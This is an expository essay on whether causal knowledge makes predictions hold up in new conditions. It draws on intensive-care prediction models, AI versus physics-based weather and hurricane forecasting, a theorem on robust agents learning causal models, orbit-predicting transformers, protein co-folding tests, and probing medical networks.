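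The skin cancer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two training populations differ in only one of the two causes. Every set of features that includes this cause then passes the test for invariance, so invariant causal prediction keeps only this cause. If the other cause shifts by *t* in a new population, the resulting predictor's error is 2 + *t*². At *t* = 3 the error is 11, far worse than any in the table.

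Some newer methods reward invariance without insisting on it, and these have done somewhat better. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used data on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to very ill patients, so use of these drugs predicts death, but how strongly it does so can depend on a hospital's habits. Anchor regression discourages a model from relying on such patterns by minimising

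total squared error + (γ − 1) × Σ nₑ × (average error in database e)²,

where nₑ is the number of observations in database e. If γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ adds a penalty for predictions that are too high or too low on average in any one database.

Londschien and colleagues tested models on databases not used in training. For predicting a blood measure of kidney function a day ahead, a well-chosen γ reduced the error by about 1% for several databases and by about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, which was the least like the others. These gains are small, but for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them. However, it was hard to choose γ in advance. The usual procedure, which leaves out one training database at a time, gave values that were reasonable for similar hospitals but too low for the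 most unusual ones.

Local data often solved the problem more directly. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients performed as well as one trained on the huge outside databases. Local data also helps in the liver example. If the hospital refits its formula after changing the blood test, the error becomes v/(1 + v), which is below 1 however noisy the test is. The causal predictor's guarantee is therefore most valuable to a hospital that must predict before it can collect new cases.

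*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a better result for a model that uses only direct causes. Its developers trained it on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under, and it remained highly accurate for older ones. But age is only one kind of shift, and the model might be less accurate at a hospital that treats patients differently. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) found that developers of clinical prediction models rarely use causal methods, and called for more comparisons on real data.

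### Theories of how causes combine

Nastl and Hardt gave their models a list of causes and let them learn from the data how the causes combine. An expert's theory often also specifies how the causes combine, and there is some evidence from economics that this helps.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared two black-box algorithms with two theories of how people value gambles. Each was used to predict the guaranteed sum that a person would consider worth as much as a given lottery. When the training and test data came from the same group of people, the algorithms were slightly more accurate than the theories for most groups. The theories were more dependable when the models were applied to a new group.

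To compare groups fairly, Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to that group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risks and losses, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both could predict a new group very well, but the random forest's failures were much worse.

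The theories and the algorithms did about equally well at predicting new groups of people when all the groups had faced the same lotteries. The theories did better when the new group faced different lotteries from those in the training data. A theory can be applied to a lottery nobody has tried, much as the laws of physics can be applied to a record heatwave. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites another case, in which economists' models gave better advice than black-box methods about cash payments to families in new settings. It also cautions that nobody yet knows how general the pattern is.

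### What experts know besides a list of causes

Knowing what a measurement means can also help. Nastl and Hardt describe models that other researchers trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested on later years. When the hospital changed its records system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models held up well if experts had first grouped the entries that measured the same thing in the body.

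Nastl and Hardt's result undermines the assumption that a prediction will hold up better in new conditions just because it is based on causes. It does not show that doctors' causal reasoning fails in such conditions, because none of the 16 tasks compared a model with a human expert.

The radiologist's argument does not depend on that assumption. The white patch is an effect of pneumonia, like the blood test in the liver example. A predictor limited to causes would have to use facts such as the patient's age and exposure to infection, and could not use the X-ray. The theorem therefore gives the radiologist no advantage over the classifier.

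Any advantage the radiologist has comes from knowing which effects are stable. Fluid in the lungs blocks X-rays the same way at every hospital, but markers and image processing differ. When the hospital buys a new scanner, the radiologist has good reason to expect fluid will still look white. Nobody has good reason to expect the classifier's cues to stay the same without knowing what they are, so the hospital should retest the classifier on images from the new scanner before relying on its old record.

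## Weather forecasting, where physics and AI are scored on the same events

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison of causal understanding and predictive record than medicine does. Meteorologists have put much of what they know about the causes of weather into equations that computers solve to produce a forecast. An AI model forecasts the same temperatures and winds, for the same places and times, without the equations. Within days, anyone can see which forecast was more accurate. Weather more extreme than any in the AI's training data tests whether the causal model holds up better in new conditions, as the theorem on causal predictors might suggest.

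### Two ways to make a forecast

Physics-based and AI models both start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that a physics-based model then solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI model applies relationships learned from past weather, which is much faster. It typically predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as its next starting point, and repeats the process to forecast up to 10 or 15 days ahead.

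Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, usually ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Physics therefore helps produce their training data and usually the starting point for their forecasts. But the AI models discussed here contain no physical equations for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

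### Record-breaking weather in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. All three were trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, though the GraphCast version used for the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data for 2018 and 2019.

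Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells, each a quarter of a degree wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. If a cell's highest August temperature in those years was 37°C, a reading of 38°C in August 2020 was a heat record. Using two readings a day, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can produce many of these records because it covers neighbouring cells and lasts for days.

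Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three AI models beat HRES on wind speed. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

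The AI models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts, near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also predicted too few records, and different models tended to make errors on the same events. The researchers attribute HRES's smaller bias to its equations, which apply at any temperature.

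People need warnings most during record heat, yet an overall score could not have revealed this weakness. Heat records made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the year's temperature readings, so even large errors on them barely affect the average.

### The forecaster's dilemma

It can be misleading to compare forecasts only on events chosen because they turned out to be extreme. Suppose that over 100 days the temperature is 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42°C on 20 days each, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The old record is 39°C. One forecaster always predicts 38°C, which is the average, and another always predicts 42°C. Their average errors are:

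| Days scored | Always predicts 38°C | Always predicts 42°C |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 2.4°C | 4.0°C |
| The 40 days that broke the record | 3.0°C | 1.0°C |
| The 20 days that broke it by 3°C | 4.0°C | 0.0°C |

The second forecaster is worse overall but looks much better on the record days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only on disasters does best by always predicting disaster. The first forecaster's error also grows with the margin by which the temperature breaks the record, even though 38°C is the best single prediction anyone could make.

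The AI models in the study resemble the first forecaster. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, which pushes a model towards the average of the possible outcomes. The developers of Pangu-Weather and Fuxi used absolute error, which pushes a model towards the median. In this example, the median is also 38°C. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which can be extreme.

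Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and report several checks. They reported errors over all weather, and HRES did not appear to exaggerate everything. They also counted false alarms. For any given share of records caught, HRES's alarms were correct more often than the AI models' alarms. Finally, they looked only at cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, but this check covered only one AI model and far fewer cases.

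These checks make it unlikely that HRES beat the AI models merely by predicting extremes too often. They do not show that the AI models are unable to go beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average would make larger errors when records are broken by wider margins, which is the pattern in the table.

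The result for temperature also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored two-day forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES with ERA5 as the reference but lost to it with the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so that part of the original finding is more secure.

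### Newer models and record heat

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the study, calls the three AI models an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts of ways the weather could develop. If 10 of 50 forecasts break a record, the predicted chance of a record is 20%. ECMWF also runs a physics-based ensemble, so researchers can compare the two kinds of ensemble. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer AI models to have similar trouble with records, but were still testing them in May 2026.

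Researchers can avoid the forecaster's dilemma by scoring the probabilities on every occasion, whether or not a record occurred. One way to do this is with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who always gives a record a 100% chance scores very badly, because no record occurs on most days.

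In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on the heat records of 2022. The models' Brier scores three days ahead, measured against the operational analysis, were 21% and 24% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble. About 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the ensemble's forecasts, compared with 9–21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of its underprediction was a bias that forecasters can remove. The AI models still had better Brier scores after the correction.

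The results were mixed when ERA5 was the reference, so Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly. Against those readings, the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7–19% better than the ensemble's. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than any temperature in the AI models' forecasts.

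Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles' forecasts for 2022, using a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat two days ahead, and 34–41% better on cold. At ten days, the leads shrank to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold. On wind, three of the AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble and one did worse. With the operational analysis as the reference, three of the four generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat records, although they mostly did better on records broken by a wide margin.

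For heat more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, the AI models' lead over the physics-based ensemble grew to 55–62% at two days. This seems to be only weak evidence against what Zhang and colleagues found, because there were just 28 such readings, some probably from the same heatwaves, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less probability to extreme heat that did not happen. On the 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

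Avoiding false alarms helps a city decide when to open cooling centres, but it is a different skill from predicting how hot an unprecedented day will be. The newer studies refute the general claim that AI cannot forecast records. They leave open whether physics-based models still have an advantage in the few cases furthest from past experience.

### Hurricanes

AI has its best official record in forecasting hurricane tracks. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez et al., 2026) compared that season's forecasts with experts' later reconstructions of each storm's path and strength. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' positions 12 to 72 hours ahead slightly better than the Center's official forecasts did. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts and every combination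 of other models from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasters could consult AI models, so their record doesn't reflect physics alone.

Google's model was still ahead in 2026, with smaller track errors than the official forecasts and all other publicly available models across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. This is based on unofficial figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

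Forecasting a storm's strength has been harder for AI. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in an area too small for ERA5 to represent properly, so an AI model trained only on such data underestimates how strong storms are. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model beat its physics-based model on track in 2025 but had no skill at predicting strength. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill at this either, so the AI model's failure is probably due more to coarse data than to a lack of physics.

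Google's hurricane model supports this explanation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained it on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms, including their peak winds. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted peak winds more accurately than HAFS, a physics-based model that the US government built for hurricanes and runs on a much finer grid. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it was the best single model for storm strength and about as good as the official forecasts.

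A model that predicts well on average can do poorly on unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Do AI forecasts behave physically?

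In real tropical cyclones, lower central pressure goes with stronger winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) checked whether AI models reproduce this relationship. One of them, Google's FGN, was trained on separate scores for each variable at each location, so its training did not directly reward a correct relationship between wind and pressure.

FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but both FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for such differences in typical values, wind and pressure varied together in both models' storms much as they did in ECMWF's analysis. The models had therefore learned something about the structure of storms. But a model can reproduce this relationship in storms like those in its training data and still be unable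 to forecast a stronger one.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that tested that ability directly. Researchers trained versions of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on data with some of the strongest tropical cyclones removed. A version trained without any storms above category 2, on a scale of 1 to 5, could not forecast category 5 storms. But when the researchers removed the strong storms from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

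Sun and colleagues call this translocation and distinguish it from extrapolation, which would mean forecasting a strong storm after seeing only weaker ones. They found translocation again in the rainfall that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, an area 100 km across around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the previous maximum of 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both predicted more than 50 mm. Fuxi predicted only about 25 mm, although its forecast one day ahead reached 44 mm.

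GraphCast's training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. To find out whether GraphCast was using them, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data that capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, but it still predicted the pattern of winds and pressure correctly. ECMWF's physics-based model had also forecast the storm well, so while the Dubai storm is evidence that AI can forecast some unprecedented local weather, it isn't evidence that AI does so better than physics-based models.

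Zhang and colleagues counted every local record as a case outside the AI's training data, but these experiments suggest that some may not have been. An August temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another, and training data from the whole world may include plenty of similar weather.

AI models can also underestimate extremes that resemble events in their training data. Sun and colleagues looked at five storms that each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30–60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to such models blurring small-scale detail, which lowers the predicted peaks. Developers may be able to reduce this blurring with new training methods. Predicting stronger storms would be a harder problem for an AI model if no storm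 above category 2 had ever been recorded. Physics-based models don't need examples of strong storms in the same way, because their equations apply to storms of any strength.

### How forecasters combine physics and AI

KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release about Zhang and colleagues' study, recommends running both kinds of model in parallel. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center already consult both. They have long relied on consensus forecasts, which average several models. Alet and colleagues calculated that a weighted average of their AI model and the existing consensus had track errors 28% smaller, on average, than the consensus alone, and errors in storm strength 6% smaller.

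Averaging helps most when models make different mistakes. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 100 km and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is about 71 km. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 95 km. Alet and colleagues found that the correlation between their model's errors and those of the physics-based models was no higher, and often lower, than the correlation between the errors of different physics-based models.

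Physics added most to the forecasts of storm strength, where the existing consensus beat the AI model at long lead times and a combination of the two beat the consensus alone up to five days ahead. Forecasters in this position can rely on both grounds for belief and use past storms to decide how much weight each deserves.

Developers can also combine physics and AI in a single model. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing parts of a physics-based model with AI components, or training an AI on extreme weather generated by physics-based simulations. The second approach could give the AI examples of storms that have never happened, as long as the simulations get the physics right.

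### Recognising an unprecedented situation in advance

A forecaster cannot reserve the physics-based model for record-breaking days, because nobody knows beforehand which days those will be. If an AI model's forecasts have a soft cap, they will look normal when they are most wrong. A forecaster could switch to the physics-based model whenever it predicts a record, but its predictions of extreme heat can also be wrong. Heat records in 2022 were about one and a half times as common in the operational analysis as ECMWF's ensemble predicted. When compared with ERA5 instead, the ensemble predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

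Another approach is to check whether current conditions lie outside the training data, but someone has to decide which conditions to check. During the Dubai storm, the wind and humidity around the city were each within their past ranges, but the amount of moisture moving north, which depends on both, was unprecedented. A program that compared wind and humidity separately with past values would have missed this. A meteorologist would know to check the combination, because moist air flowing into a storm feeds its rain.

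Such a check could also raise a false alarm. The flow of moisture was new for Dubai, but GraphCast forecast the rain well because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. To judge whether the AI's record applied, a forecaster would have had to search the training data for storms from any region that worked in the same way. Sun and colleagues used their knowledge of storms to make this kind of search, excluding tropical cyclones because their heavy rain has a different cause.

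Forecasters can test a proposed warning sign on thousands of past storms and heatwaves, a large advantage over a radiologist with a handful of unusual patients. For the most extreme weather, however, they have little more evidence than the radiologist, as the 28 heat readings show. They then have to use what they know about the causes of weather to judge whether the AI has learned from anything similar.

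## Whether an accurate predictor must have learned the mechanism

If an AI could predict well only by learning how its subject works, a good record would be evidence that it had a causal model. The radiologist could then assume that the classifier had learned something about fluid in the lungs, even though nobody could see it in the network. A theorem supports a version of this idea, but only for systems that succeed under a very wide range of conditions. Researchers have found systems that predict almost perfectly within a narrower range without having learned the mechanism.

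### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. An agent here is anything that chooses an output to achieve a goal, including a classifier that chooses labels. Richens and Everitt measure decisions by regret, which is how far an agent's average score falls below the best possible average under the same conditions. If regret is zero under every shift, an investigator can work out the true causal model from the agent's decisions alone. If regret is small, the investigator can work out an approximate model that may lack some weak causal links. The limit on its errors grows in proportion to the regret.

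The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The shifts include every way of setting or altering each variable that matters to the task, even variables the agent cannot observe, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The agent's decision does not affect the things on which its score depends. A diagnosis meets this condition because it does not change the disease, but a treatment does not.
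- The best decision depends on the conditions. If "pneumonia" were always the best answer, an agent could give it without knowing anything.
- The numbers describing the environment are not finely tuned. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but never its average, and the agent's decisions might then reveal nothing about that variable.

Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, so the agent still needs all the same knowledge when it isn't told. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the outcome, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that covers such tasks.

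### How an agent's decisions reveal causes

Suppose a toxin damages the liver in 80% of people who take it, and 30% of people who don't take it have liver damage anyway. A predictor must say whether a patient's liver is damaged and scores a point for each right answer. An investigator wants to find the two percentages but can see only the predictor's answers.

The investigator describes a ward in which a random share *q* of the patients took the toxin on a doctor's orders, while the rest received a treatment that guarantees a healthy liver. The chance that a patient has liver damage is then 0.8*q*. An ideal predictor answers "healthy" when this chance is below 0.5 and "damaged" when it is above 0.5, so it switches at *q* = 0.625. The investigator finds the switching point by trying different values of *q*, and then calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

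In a second ward, a share *q* of the patients never took the toxin, and the rest are certain to have liver damage. The chance of damage is 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*), which equals 50% at *q* = 0.714. The answer switches at that point, so the investigator can use it to calculate the 30% chance of damage without the toxin. Damage is more common when a doctor gives the toxin than when nobody does, so the toxin is a cause of damage. The full proof applies this method to every variable that affects the score, working backwards from effects to their causes.

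The proof shows that an agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores the model in a form anyone could read or reasons with it. An enormous table listing the right decision for every possible shift would also satisfy the theorem.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients to relearn the job. To keep making good decisions in all such wards, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similarly accurate causal model.

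### Why success in one setting is not enough

An accurate record from a single set of conditions does not show that a predictor has learned the mechanism. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 are depressed and sleep badly, 40 have neither problem, 10 only sleep badly and 10 are only depressed. A predictor that labels people depressed if they sleep badly, and not depressed otherwise, is right about 80 of them, whether or not bad sleep causes depression.

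These figures could arise because bad sleep causes depression or because depression causes bad sleep. Suppose a new pill makes everyone sleep well, so that the predictor calls nobody depressed. If bad sleep was the cause, depression falls to 20% and the predictor is still correct for 80 of the 100 people. If depression was the cause, half the people are still depressed and the predictor is correct for only 50. Its record before the pill would have been the same in either case, however many people were tested.

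An external test adds a second set of conditions, or perhaps a few more, which is far short of every possible change to every variable. The theorem also does not cover some differences between hospitals, because Richens and Everitt do not count a change in how cases get into the data as an intervention. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, for example, older patients seemed to be at lower risk because of who was admitted to hospital. The theorem therefore gives the radiologist no reason to think that the classifier has learned how pneumonia works.

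### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts the motion of planets would discover gravity on the way. Johannes Kepler had found that planets follow ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them:

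F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions (R² above 0.9999) in solar systems it had not seen.

The researchers then gave the network a small number of true forces and trained it further to predict the rest. A network that already used something like Newton's law should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They also had a program search for a formula that described the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so distance had no effect. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time for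 a comparison model that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

This result is consistent with the theorem, because all the solar systems came from one simulation without interventions. But it shows that even a nearly perfect record can reveal little about what a system has learned.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this too roughly to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the network more robust.

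The new network predicted orbits well, but how accurately it represented forces depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100 positions, it internally represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of 0.998) and the forces less precisely (about 0.9). When the researchers limited it to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's law requires, it represented the forces almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

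The version that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two by their records would therefore have picked the one without the mechanism. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version would do better in situations unlike its training data. For instance, a planet with a second star nearby would no longer follow an ellipse. However, a network that had learned the pull of only one sun would also need information about the second star.

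### Changing the pocket where a drug binds

Biologists have run a similar test on AI systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predict where a drug or another small molecule will bind to a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, often with a pocket where such a molecule can sit. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites tests in which AlphaFold 3 was given the location of the pocket and placed over 93% of molecules to within 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A standard physics-based program placed about 60% that accurately.

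A molecule stays in a protein's pocket because it fits and because the amino acids around it attract it. Masters and colleagues changed those amino acids, asked four AI systems to predict the result, and ran physics simulations to check what should happen. The table gives the results for the protein CDK2 and ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy.

| Change to the pocket | Chance that ATP is bound, in the simulation | AI predictions |
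|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four place ATP in the pocket |
| Removing the parts that hold ATP | 42% | All four still place it there |
| Filling the pocket with bulky amino acids | 0% | Two leave it fully inside, two shift it |
| Swapping in amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP stays in the original pocket |

The first change is weak evidence against the AI systems, because the simulation also often left ATP in place. The other two are much stronger evidence, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Three of the four systems made the same kind of mistake with a second protein that was not in their training data.

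Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 pairs of proteins and molecules. In its high-confidence predictions, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of the molecules correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still placed 42–52% of them in the same position. Many of its predictions therefore changed, but more than half of those that should have changed did not.

The researchers suggest that this happens because much of the input stays the same. Most of these systems search databases for related proteins before making a prediction, and changing a few amino acids hardly affects what the search finds. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, report a result that fits this explanation. They changed up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted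 roughly the original fold for the average single-chain protein. ESMFold, which does not search for related proteins, usually abandoned the original fold between 20% and 40%. Nobody has measured the true shapes of most of these altered proteins, so ESMFold's greater sensitivity does not prove that it was more accurate. But AlphaFold 3 also barely responded to changes in 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch shape.

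### A good record on new drug molecules

A system that fails such tests can still be very useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 against unpublished X-ray structures of molecules bound to a coronavirus protein. On the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for a physics-based program. It did about as well on molecules unlike any in its training data, so it had not just memorised the answers.

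Some of the molecules make the protein change shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted only four of 19 cases of one such change and none of 20 cases of another, yet it generally placed the molecules well. Kim and colleagues see this as support for the idea that these systems learn particular patterns of contact between molecules and proteins instead of the deeper physics.

A predictor may rely on both physics and memory. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to find structures that a similar system, Boltz-2, produces only rarely. Boltz-2 had learned realistic changes of shape, but it favoured shapes close to those in its training data. Hasyim concludes that it had learned some physics and memorised some structures.

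A chemist can therefore rely on AlphaFold 3's record when asking where a new molecule will sit in a familiar pocket. That record is much weaker evidence about whether a mutation would stop a drug from binding, because a mutation is an intervention on the pocket. Physics can also add to the AI's predictions. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of 3,766 artificial proteins designed to bind to a target. Physics-based scores helped identify the proteins that did bind, beyond what the AI systems' own confidence scores could do.

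### Sullivan on link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can use an accurate but opaque model to understand a subject without first examining the model's inner workings. She thinks understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. One of her examples is a medical system that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other problems more accurately than its competitors. On her view, independent evidence that the patterns it uses are connected with schizophrenia would help doctors understand the illness more than a complete account of its calculations, which would not tell them why people develop it.

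A pneumonia classifier is more promising than the network said to recognise criminals by their faces. Both are opaque, but doctors know why pneumonia changes how a lung looks, and nobody has comparable evidence about faces and crime.

But a known link between the lungs and the disease is not enough if the network bases its predictions on something else. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks relied mostly on other parts of the image, even though the images contained real signs of the disease. Sullivan's view allows for this. Sullivan later wrote that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features on which it bases its decisions.

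The orbit networks are a harder case for Sullivan. Both versions tracked the planets closely, but an astronomer could learn about forces from only one of them. Liu and colleagues had to examine the networks' internal calculations to tell which. Some philosophers similarly object that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a model requires knowing more about the model itself. Sullivan partly agrees in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm.

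### Altering the input

The most direct way to find out what a classifier relies on is to change one feature of the input and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers on X-rays, and Masters and colleagues did it with proteins. Because this is an experiment on the classifier, it can show that an output depends on a feature and is not merely correlated with it.

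With this method, testers can only change features they have thought of, and an altered image may be so unnatural that the system's response to it is weak evidence of how it assesses ordinary patients. Testers also have to understand the mechanism themselves to know how a correct prediction would change. Masters and colleagues expected ATP to leave the altered pockets because they understood why it binds, and they still needed simulations to discover that one of their three changes was a poor test.

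### Probing the network's internal calculations

Researchers can also train a probe, a very simple model used to read a fact, such as the presence of a chest drain, from a network's internal calculations. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to successive stages of MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They used the probes to detect disease and looked for the stage at which the probes' predictions became confident.

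For collapsed lungs, confidence rose sharply in the later stages. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had linked this pattern to cues in one part of an image. A drain is such a cue, but confidence rose for patients with collapsed lungs whether or not they had a drain, so the probes may have been detecting the disease. In a second collection of X-rays, Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the pattern came from the scanner's noise or from a letter "R" in the corner of some images. They also looked at five images labelled as having no drain and saw a drain in three.

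Comparing performance on X-rays with and without chest drains was simpler and more informative. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without, according to a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite. MedCLIP's final probe had AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. A hospital can make this comparison without access to the network's internal calculations, provided someone has labelled the drains correctly.

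Even when a probe finds information in a network, the network may not use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which medical networks often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

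In a 2022 study that Richens and Everitt discuss, Li and colleagues examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in the training games.

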